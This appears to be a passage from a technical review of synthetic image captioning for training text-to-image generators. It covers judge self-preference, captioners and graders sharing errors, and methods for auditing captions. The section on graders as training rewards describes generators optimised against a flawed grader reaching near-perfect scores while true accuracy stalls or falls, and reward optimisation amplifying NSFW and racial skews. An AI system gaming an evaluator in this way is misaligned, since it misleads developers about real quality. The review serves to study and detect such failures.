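VLMs favour their own captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs each write a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images, then had every VLM score all 54,000 captions. A model that writes good captions might deserve the high score it gives itself, so they compared each model's score for its own captions with the scores all 12 models gave those captions, after adjusting for how high each model's scores tended to be.

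By this measure, every model favoured its own captions. InternVL2.5-8B did so most strongly, scoring its captions 3.02 standard deviations above their average score. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions from other LLaVA models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unusually high score to one of its own captions that contained a hallucination. Koyama and colleagues suspect that VLMs give high scores to text they would likely have written themselves.

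This is a problem for developers who use a VLM to check captions, but it doesn't apply directly to grading images. A generated image contains no phrasing for the grader to prefer, and Tao and colleagues found that images keep few traces of a captioner's style. For images, the concern is that the captioner and the grader misread the same pictures.

Shared language priors could lead a grader to miss errors that a captioner caused. *Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment* (2025) had VLMs rate the accuracy of their own image descriptions, first with the image and then without it. The two sets of ratings had a moderate positive correlation, so the first set partly reflected how plausible the text sounded. A grader that rates images this way might pass a picture of an empty beach for a prompt that asks for a surfboard, because surfboards often go with beaches. If a captioner's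 language prior had added surfboards to the training captions of empty beaches, the grader would then miss the error those captions caused.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of shared errors in image grading. It compares two ways to improve Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In one, the generator makes 16 images for a prompt and a VLM, InternVL3.5-8B, picks the best. The other uses a single image from a version of the generator trained further with GenEval's detector as its reward. Qwen3-VL-8B graded the results for 398 prompts, and so did people who did not know which method had produced each image.

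| | Picked from 16 | Single image after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, according to people | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Correct, according to Qwen3-VL | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Correct images that Qwen3-VL passed | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Wrong images that Qwen3-VL passed | 34.7% | 18.8% |

People preferred the trained version by 5.5 points, but Qwen3-VL's grades did not show this difference. It was equally good at recognising correct images from both methods, but it passed nearly twice as many of the wrong images when another VLM had picked them. If it had passed only 18.8% of those, its grades would have favoured the trained version by about 4 points. Two other VLM graders, one from another family and one four times as large, made the same mistake.

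The picked images are an unusual sample because InternVL picked each one over 15 others, so their errors tend to be ones that a VLM misses. The two models are also not fully independent, because InternVL3.5-8B is built on a Qwen3 language model.

There is less evidence that a grader favours generators from its own family. In the GenEval 2 results, Qwen3-VL's score for Qwen-Image was 7.0 points above the human score, about the same as for Bagel. The difference was 13.6 points for Google's Gemini. The model and human scores aren't on exactly the same scale, but simple favouritism should have produced a larger difference for Qwen-Image than for Gemini.

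No published study seems to have measured a captioner's errors and a grader's errors together. Bhatnagar studied a model that picks images, not one that writes training captions. *CAPEval* (2026) comes close by studying the captions. It checks each caption against a list of facts about the image, measuring how many the caption mentions and how many of those it gets right. It then trains generators that differ only in the source of their captions.

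In a joint study, researchers could build on the same kind of experiment by training one generator on captions from Qwen and an identical one on captions from Gemini, then having both VLMs and a group of people grade the images from each. If each VLM overrated the generator trained on its own captions more than the other VLM did, shared errors would be the likely cause.

### Graders as training rewards

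A grader that only reports a score can't make a generator worse. But many developers also train generators to raise a grader's score, which turns its mistakes into targets. They usually add a penalty that keeps the generator close to its original behaviour. In theory, the result of this training is:

new share of x ∝ old share of x × exp(R(x)/β)

R(x) is the grader's reward for image x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and β makes each passing image 10 times as likely relative to a failing one. If a grader always gives the same image the same verdict, the two graders from the invented example would have these effects:

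| Grader used as the reward | True accuracy before | Score before | True accuracy after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 66% | 92% | 95% |
| Shares the captioner's weakness | 70% | 87% | 72% | 99% |

Training with the weak grader produces a nearly perfect score but barely improves true accuracy. In the bird example, the grader passes wrong images more often than correct ones, so training would lower true accuracy from 40% to 30% while raising the score from 84% to 98%.

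Real training follows this formula only loosely. Bhatnagar found that the odds of a correct image rose about sixfold on average, but the increase varied widely between prompts. The trained generator also solved 20 prompts that the original had failed in 128 attempts each.

The same experiment provides good evidence that a reward with different weaknesses can train a generator to do what it didn't learn from captions. GenEval's detector determines position from coordinates, so it doesn't depend on a VLM's ability to distinguish left from right. On the 79 prompts that specified a position, the trained generator made one image per prompt, and people judged 92.4% of them correct. The original generator had eight attempts per prompt and produced at least one correct image for only 51.9% of the prompts.

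A grader that resembles the reward can exaggerate such gains. Bhatnagar also graded the images with a detector that used the same CLIP colour classifier as the reward. It passed 89.7% of the correct images from the trained generator, but only 78.9% of the correct images that InternVL had picked from the original generator's output. Its grades therefore showed a gap of 10.8 points, about twice the gap people found. Most of the unevenness came from prompts that mention colours. The unevenness remained when the grader used a different colour classifier, so the shared classifier can't be the only cause.

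Rewards can also change features that nobody asked for. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied reward models, which score images for quality, human preference or fit with the prompt. They left the generator's weights alone and adjusted only its starting noise ε to raise the reward R for a prompt p:

ε* = arg max R(G(ε, p), p)

After optimisation with the reward model PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as not safe for work rose by 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. In another test, the prompts did not mention race or gender. After optimisation with either ImageReward or HPS, two other reward models, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as White.

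For prompts about occupations, the scores also correlated with the share of women who hold each job in the United States. If captions have already led a generator to depict mechanics as men, such a reward could strengthen that tendency. Brack and colleagues also used PickScore to measure prompt following, so some of the differences between their generators could reflect its biases in scoring images of people. Adjusting the noise differs from training the weights, however, so the effects may not be the same size in training.

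Some developers have started checking for unwanted habits of this kind. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which trains generators with a critic model, uses InternVL3.5-38B to answer four yes-or-no questions about visual styles the prompt did not request. It also reports results on one benchmark from two graders, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B.

### Captioning generated images

Generated images are now used to train new generators, and captioners describe them too. Three of i1's datasets contain images from GPT-Image, FLUX and Midjourney, which Zeng and colleagues captioned with Qwen3-VL. The first stage of training weighted 11 datasets equally, so these three supplied about 27% of the examples.

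These images can also link a generator's training data to the benchmark used to test it. One project produced both PRISM-Bench and FLUX-Reason-6M, one of the three datasets. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three datasets, i1's PRISM-Bench score fell; when they removed the real photographs, its DPG-Bench score fell. Part of the PRISM-Bench drop may be because that benchmark also grades visual appeal, and generated images tend to look polished. A generator trained only on the GPT-Image dataset, which comes from a different project, also did well on PRISM-Bench.

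A new caption can correct an earlier generator's mistake. If someone asks for a dog to the left of a cat and gets a dog on the right, training on that image with its original prompt would teach the wrong meaning of "left". A good captioner would write that the dog is on the right, which makes the picture a useful example. But a captioner with the same weakness as the one that captioned the earlier generator's training images may write "left" again. In the bird example, it would label generated pictures of species B as "A", just as it did with the photographs, and each round of training would add more mislabeled pictures.

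Captioners may also be less reliable on generated images than on photographs. In *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make matching versions of photographs from two hallucination tests. They had GPT-4 describe each photograph, corrected the description, generated several images from it and kept the one closest to the original. The table gives results for five of the VLMs they tested. "False objects" is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and "coverage" is the share of annotated objects that the description mentions.

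| VLM | False objects, photographs | False objects, generated images | Coverage, photographs | Coverage, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.2% | 12.1% | 50.8% | 43.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 6.8% | 10.0% | 49.3% | 33.8% |
| LLaVA-1 | 11.7% | 14.2% | 49.9% | 47.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 14.8% | 17.2% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 22.1% | 22.2% | 49.9% | 45.3% |

Every model hallucinated at least slightly more on the generated images than on photographs, and covered less of their content. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, the two most accurate VLMs on photographs, had the largest increases in false objects. Gao and colleagues trace the problem to the component that converts image features into input for the language model. This component handles generated images differently from photographs, even when both show the same things.

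Some of the difference may come from the images. If Stable Diffusion left out a small object and the filter missed the omission, a VLM that correctly didn't mention the object would get a lower coverage score. The VLMs also date from 2023, and the images came from an early generator. Newer generators make more realistic images, which may have narrowed the gap, but their mistakes are harder for a captioner to detect.

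## Ways of correcting captions and checking their effects

Some corrections target a single problem. Developers can vary caption length to help with short prompts, give the captioner alt-text to help it with names, or reduce the weight of predictable words to limit the effect of hallucinations. More general methods mix in human text, combine several captions, fix the caption's format, or score a caption by the image it produces. Each method leaves some errors, so developers also need to check their captions and finished generators.

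### Mixing in human text

Betker and colleagues kept some of the original human-written captions in OpenAI's training data to counter recurring patterns in the synthetic ones, but in their tests, CLIP scores always rose as the share of synthetic captions increased.

The CLIP score could have detected some of the problems that human text is supposed to prevent. Its reference texts were original captions, and if these were also the prompts, a generator that failed on unfamiliar punctuation would have scored badly. But even the 95% mix included about 51 million training examples with original captions over 500,000 steps, which may be enough to prevent that failure. A run without any original captions would have been a better test, but OpenAI did not report one.

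The score cannot detect a loss of variety, and it can also miss improvements. In *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, Amazon researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2's network on 250 million images, first with alt-text alone and then with an equal mix of alt-text and synthetic captions. They tried two ways of choosing from each image's five synthetic captions.

| Training captions | TIFA | ImageReward | CLIP score | FID (lower is better) |
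|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text only | 0.810 | 0.345 | 26.9 | 17.9 |
| Half alt-text, half random choice of five captions | 0.835 | 0.524 | 27.0 | 18.9 |
| Half alt-text, half top-ranked caption | 0.833 | 0.513 | 27.1 | 18.3 |

The mix improved TIFA and ImageReward but hardly changed the CLIP score. The same paper found that a generator trained on unfiltered web data had a higher CLIP score than one trained on cleaned data, because its images contained more meme text. A developer who chose training data by CLIP score alone could end up with a generator that adds unwanted text to images.

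An equal mix also preserves vocabulary. Adding synthetic captions to the Amazon dataset raised the average number of nouns per image from 7.0 to 12.8, and the number of different nouns rose slightly, from 1.2 million to 1.3 million. The vocabulary shrank when PixArt-α's developers replaced all the alt-text. The Amazon experiment compared only 0% and 50% synthetic captions, so it doesn't show whether 95% would have been even better.

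Developers can also choose between the web caption and a model-written one for each image. Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues did this for training CLIP models in *Improving multimodal datasets with image captioning* (2023). They kept the web caption for the 30% of images whose captions matched them most closely, as scored by an existing CLIP model. For the other images, they used captions from BLIP-2, provided these met the same threshold for matching the image. The table gives the resulting models' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs when the training data was selected from a pool of 128 million images.

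| Captions used to train CLIP | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| All web captions | 17.6% |
| Best-matching 30% of web captions | 27.3% |
| All BLIP-2 captions | 28.1% |
| Best 30% of web captions, plus BLIP-2 captions that pass the threshold | 31.7% |

The advantage of a similar mix over the best selection of web captions shrank to 1.2 points with a pool of 1.28 billion images. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2's limited vocabulary matters more as the dataset grows.

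The best share of synthetic captions for CLIP may be wrong for a generator. Xu and colleagues found that CLIP did best with 15% synthetic captions and generators with 100%. The filter also handles spatial relations poorly, as CLIP does. It can reject an unrelated caption, such as an advertisement for plumbing supplies, but will pass many captions that get positions wrong.

Mixing human and synthetic captions, at any ratio, doesn't correct the mistakes in the synthetic ones. If the two kinds look different enough, a generator can learn largely separate word meanings from each. It then applies the meanings people gave the words to prompts that look like alt-text, and the captioner's meanings, including its mistakes, to long descriptions. A service that rewrites every prompt into a long description would therefore mostly use the captioner's meanings.

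### Several captions or several captioners

Zeng and colleagues compared one caption per image with five, all written by Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. The differences were small in a test generator trained only on ImageNet-22K. Five captions raised the PRISM-Bench score from 50.8 to 51.9 but lowered the DPG-Bench score from 83.7 to 83.6. The score for long text rose from 0.007 to 0.010, which is still almost zero.

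Drawing at random from five captions leaves their accuracy unchanged. If a captioner misnames 10% of the photographs of a common bird, about 10% of the captions will still be wrong. But the same photograph can have the right name on one pass through the data and the wrong name on another. This makes it harder for the generator to memorise a mistake, which could be why extra captions helped more when the researchers used fewer images.

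To remove errors, a developer would have to compare the captions and keep only the details that appear in most of them. In the earlier bird example, only 40% of the images captioned "A" show the right bird. The table shows what three captioners with the same error rates could achieve.

| How the three captions are used | Mistakes are independent | All three make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one at random | 40% correct | 40% correct |
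| Keep the name "A" if at least two agree | 72% correct | 40% correct |

Voting therefore works only if the captioners make different mistakes. It also tends to remove rare names, since a correct name that only one of the three captioners knows would lose the vote.

Drawing captions at random from several captioners can still dilute an error that only one captioner tends to make. If two of the three misnamed 1% of the common birds instead of 10%, the mix would be 62.5% correct. That beats the worst captioner's 40%, but using either of the better ones alone would give 87%. Mixing mostly protects a developer who doesn't know which captioner is best.

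Captioners from the same family probably do not make independent mistakes, because they tend to share training data and components. Zeng and colleagues compared five Qwen captioners but did not test this. They measured the generators trained on the captions, not how often the captioners were wrong about the same image. Using models from different companies may not be enough, since Bhatnagar found that graders from two families overrated the same set of images.

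Measuring how often two captioners make the same mistakes would be fairly easy. If each is wrong about 10% of a set of images, both would be wrong on about 1% of the images if their mistakes were independent, and on 10% if their mistakes were identical. A few thousand images with human-checked facts would be enough to distinguish the two cases. Nguyen and colleagues left open whether combining captioners would make the text more diverse. The MONET team has since tried combining them, but their test favoured the mix.

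### Captions with fixed fields

Model-written captions normally vary in what they mention and in what order. Fixed fields remove some of that variation. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde et al., 2025) used LLaVA-NeXT to describe 19 million images in four numbered sentences covering the subject, setting, aesthetics and camera perspective.

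They argue that a fixed order makes learning easier. Four self-contained sentences can appear in 24 orders that all mean the same thing. A generator trained on free text has to learn to treat these versions alike, or in the paper's notation:

f(g · x) = f(x)

Here x is the function that turns a caption into numbers for the generator f, and g is any change to the caption that preserves its meaning, such as swapping two sentences. If every caption uses the same order, the generator never has to learn this rule.

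To test the idea, Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned PixArt-Σ and Stable Diffusion 2 on the structured captions, and fine-tuned copies of both models on the same captions with the sentences shuffled differently for each image. Two VLMs then estimated how likely each generated image was to show what its caption described. The models trained on captions with a fixed sentence order consistently scored higher.

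This was a well-controlled test of sentence order, since both sets of captions contained the same information. It did not test whether these four fields are better than others or than an ordinary paragraph. One of the graders was a LLaVA model, like the captioner.

The researchers chose the fields, and the wording of their instruction strongly affected the captions. LLaVA-NeXT tended to leave out either aesthetics or camera details until the researchers requested each separately, and "image aesthetic" worked better than "image style". The words "camera", "image", "aesthetic" and "perspective" then became some of the most common in the dataset. Wan-Image's list of attributes varies by type of image, so a caption for a chart doesn't need to include a camera angle.

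Required caption fields could correct some defaults. For example, if captions that omit a kitchen's colour mostly describe white kitchens, requiring every kitchen caption to state the colour would remove that imbalance. Merchant and colleagues' four fields are too broad for this, because a sentence about the setting can still omit the colour. Narrower fields would help only with features someone thought to include. Users also leave fields blank in their prompts, so a prompt rewriter might have to fill them in, and its choices would become the new defaults.

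A caption can follow a fixed format and still be inaccurate. A script removed about 17,000 captions that broke the format, but it could not check whether the rest were accurate. A captioner that must fill every field may also guess or add filler. LLaVA-NeXt often repeated the subject or setting in the last two sentences of its captions. In one published caption for a picture of a couple, the camera sentence includes the claim that a low angle "emphasizes their connection," which is interpretation rather than a camera detail.

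### Scoring a caption by redrawing the image

A good caption should contain enough information for someone to draw a similar picture. Researchers can test this automatically by having a VLM describe an image and a generator draw a new one from the description. An image encoder then turns both images into embeddings, and the score is the cosine similarity between them. The CLIP score is computed the same way, but between an image and a text. The method needs no human-written captions. It should also catch cases where the VLM refuses entirely to describe the image, since a picture generated from a refusal is unlikely to resemble the original.

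*MMGenBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the loop to compare VLMs, and the current version covers 68 of them. To check the scores, nine volunteers chose the better caption in 1,000 pairs. The redrawing score matched the volunteers' majority choice on 90.0% of the pairs, compared with 82.1% for GPT-5.5 judging the captions directly and 60.7% for a simple CLIP comparison of image and caption.

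The two captions in each of those pairs came from different VLMs, so one often covered much more than the other. Detecting a single false fact is harder. Huang and colleagues took 150 correct captions, changed one fact in each, and generated images from both versions with FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The table shows how often the correct caption scored higher. The last two columns include only cases where two VLMs confirmed that each image showed the fact as its caption described it.

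| Fact changed | FLUX.1-dev, all cases | Stable Diffusion 3.5, all cases | FLUX.1-dev, fact drawn | Stable Diffusion 3.5, fact drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 63.3% | 76.7% | 73.9% | 90.5% |
| Geometry | 73.3% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Position | 73.3% | 60.0% | 82.6% | 89.5% |
| Count | 60.0% | 63.3% | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| Text | 80.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| All | 70.0% | 72.7% | 81.3% | 85.0% |

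Across both generators, the correct caption got the better score 71.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each type of fact had only 30 examples, so the differences between rows are uncertain. If a developer used these scores to choose better and worse captions for training a captioner, nearly three in ten pairs that differed by one fact would give no signal or the wrong one. The score is least reliable for facts the generator can't draw, such as counts and positions, and captioners tend to have trouble with these too.

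Omissions lowered the score on average, but a generator can fill in missing details. If it draws white kitchens by default, the caption "a kitchen" will reproduce a white kitchen as well as "a white kitchen" does, while the caption for a red kitchen must state the colour. A captioner trained on this score could therefore learn to mention colour only when it is unusual, which is how such defaults arise.

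A worse problem arises if the generator learns the captioner's wrong use of a word. Suppose a captioner always writes "left hand" for the hand on the left side of the picture, even when the person is facing the camera and it is their right hand. A generator trained on these captions learns the same convention, so it redraws the picture correctly from the false caption. The false caption then gets a high score, and the correct one could score lower.

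Partial agreement also weakens the method. In the bird example, suppose the captioner writes "B" whenever it doesn't write "A". A generator trained perfectly on accurate captions would never draw species B from the name "A". One trained on the captioner's output would draw species B 95% of the time from the correct name and 60% of the time from the wrong one. If the captioner always misnames the same photographs, a guidance strength of 3 raises these figures to 99% and 81%, which leaves the correct name with only a small advantage.

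Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their components could fail in the same ways. The VLMs ranked in nearly the same order with four different generators, but the generators could still share an error if they learned from similar captions. A generator trained on human-written captions would be a better check on what words mean, even if its pictures were worse.

Redrawing also takes a lot of computing power. Huang and colleagues needed 36 seconds per image on one H20 chip. At that speed, scoring one caption for each of 100 million images would take about a million GPU-hours, compared with about 1,500 GPU-hours to caption all of GPIC on faster chips. A faster generator would help, but for now the loop is more practical for testing or training a captioner than for checking a whole dataset.

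Several other projects also use redrawn images. According to Huang and colleagues, Visual Fact Checker compares the original and redrawn images with CLIP, CAMScore compares them at several levels of detail, and ITIScore adds a scoring model trained on human ratings. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis*, which uses redrawn images to train a captioner, could also miss a mistake that the captioner and generator share.

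### Auditing the captions

Developers can find many problems before training by counting the words in captions. A count can show that a captioner never writes "closed", that it starts every caption the same way, or that thousands of its captions are apologies. OpenAI counted words to measure the gender imbalance caused by its image filters. Counting takes little enough compute to run on every caption.

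People have to look at images to judge whether a word is true or how often the captioner should have used it, because counts alone can't show either. To find a skewed default, they could label the colour of 500 kitchens and compare the results with how often the captions mention each colour. To find false statements, they should sample captions that contain a particular word. In the earlier surfboard example, 49% of the captions that mention a surfboard are wrong, but a random sample of 1,000 captions from a large collection might include only one or two of them. Checking 100 captions that contain the word would measure the error rate to within about 10 percentage points.

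Standard captioning scores are a poor guide to how useful captions are for training. Nguyen and colleagues compared BLIP-2 with a version trained further on COCO's human captions. The extra training raised its CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human captions, from 80.6 to 119.7. But the number of different three-word sequences in a million captions fell from 2.72 million to 1.97 million, and the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP model trained on the captions fell from 28.1% to 22.7%. The CLIP model did get better at matching images with captions, so the best captioner depended on the task.

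### Searching for narrow results

Some defaults show up only in the finished generator, and nobody can test every prompt. Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MINETHEGAP*, search for the worst ones automatically. A language model writes 15 short prompts, and the generator makes 15 images from each. The language model also writes 15 more specific versions of each prompt, to represent what a person might reasonably expect. The method then uses CLIP to compare every version i with every image j, which gives a table of similarities S, and calculates:

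score = ½ [Q(maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ) + Q(maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ)] / mean(S)

The first term is low when some versions have no matching image. For example, if every image shows a dog on grass, a version with the dog on a beach has no good match and the score falls. The second term is low when some images match none of the versions. Q takes the fourth-lowest of the 15 values, so one odd result doesn't decide the score.

Each round keeps the five prompts with the lowest scores. The language model then writes two variations of each and adds five new prompts for the next round. In one result, FLUX.1 Schnell always put a playing dog on a grassy field. The generators could usually draw the missing alternatives when the prompt specified them, so patterns like this were defaults rather than gaps in ability.

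Cohen and colleagues checked the score against US employment statistics. For occupations drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.4, its ranking correlated at 0.72 with how unevenly men and women hold each job. People also compared images from prompts found by the search with those from random prompts. A majority considered the prompt from the search less biased in only 4 of 40 comparisons.

The search depends on the range that the language model treats as reasonable, and CLIP can miss differences in position or count. The search also doesn't identify why a default is narrow. Cohen and colleagues found that stronger guidance made the results narrower, so a narrow default doesn't have to come from captions. A developer could search the training captions for wording like the prompt and look at the matching images. If those images vary as little as the generated ones, the captions or the image collection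 are the likely cause. If they vary more, guidance or later training is more likely.

### Retraining on the same images

The only direct way to separate the effect of captions from that of the images is to train identical generators on the same images with different captions, as Zeng and colleagues did with their five captioners. This takes a lot of computing time. Their project's more than 300 controlled experiments, which covered all aspects of i1, took over 700,000 hours on Google's TPU chips, or roughly 2,300 hours each on average.

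When Zeng and colleagues cut ImageNet-22K from 13.7 million images to 400,000 and kept the length of training the same, the scores fell only slightly. A developer could therefore compare captioners with about 3% of the captions. But a bird that appears once in every 100,000 images would have only 4 pictures left instead of 137, so the smaller set would be a poor test of rare names.

Even a full comparison shows only which set of captions works better, not why. To find the cause, researchers have to change a single property of one set, such as whether the captions include names, and then have people or an independent detector grade the results.
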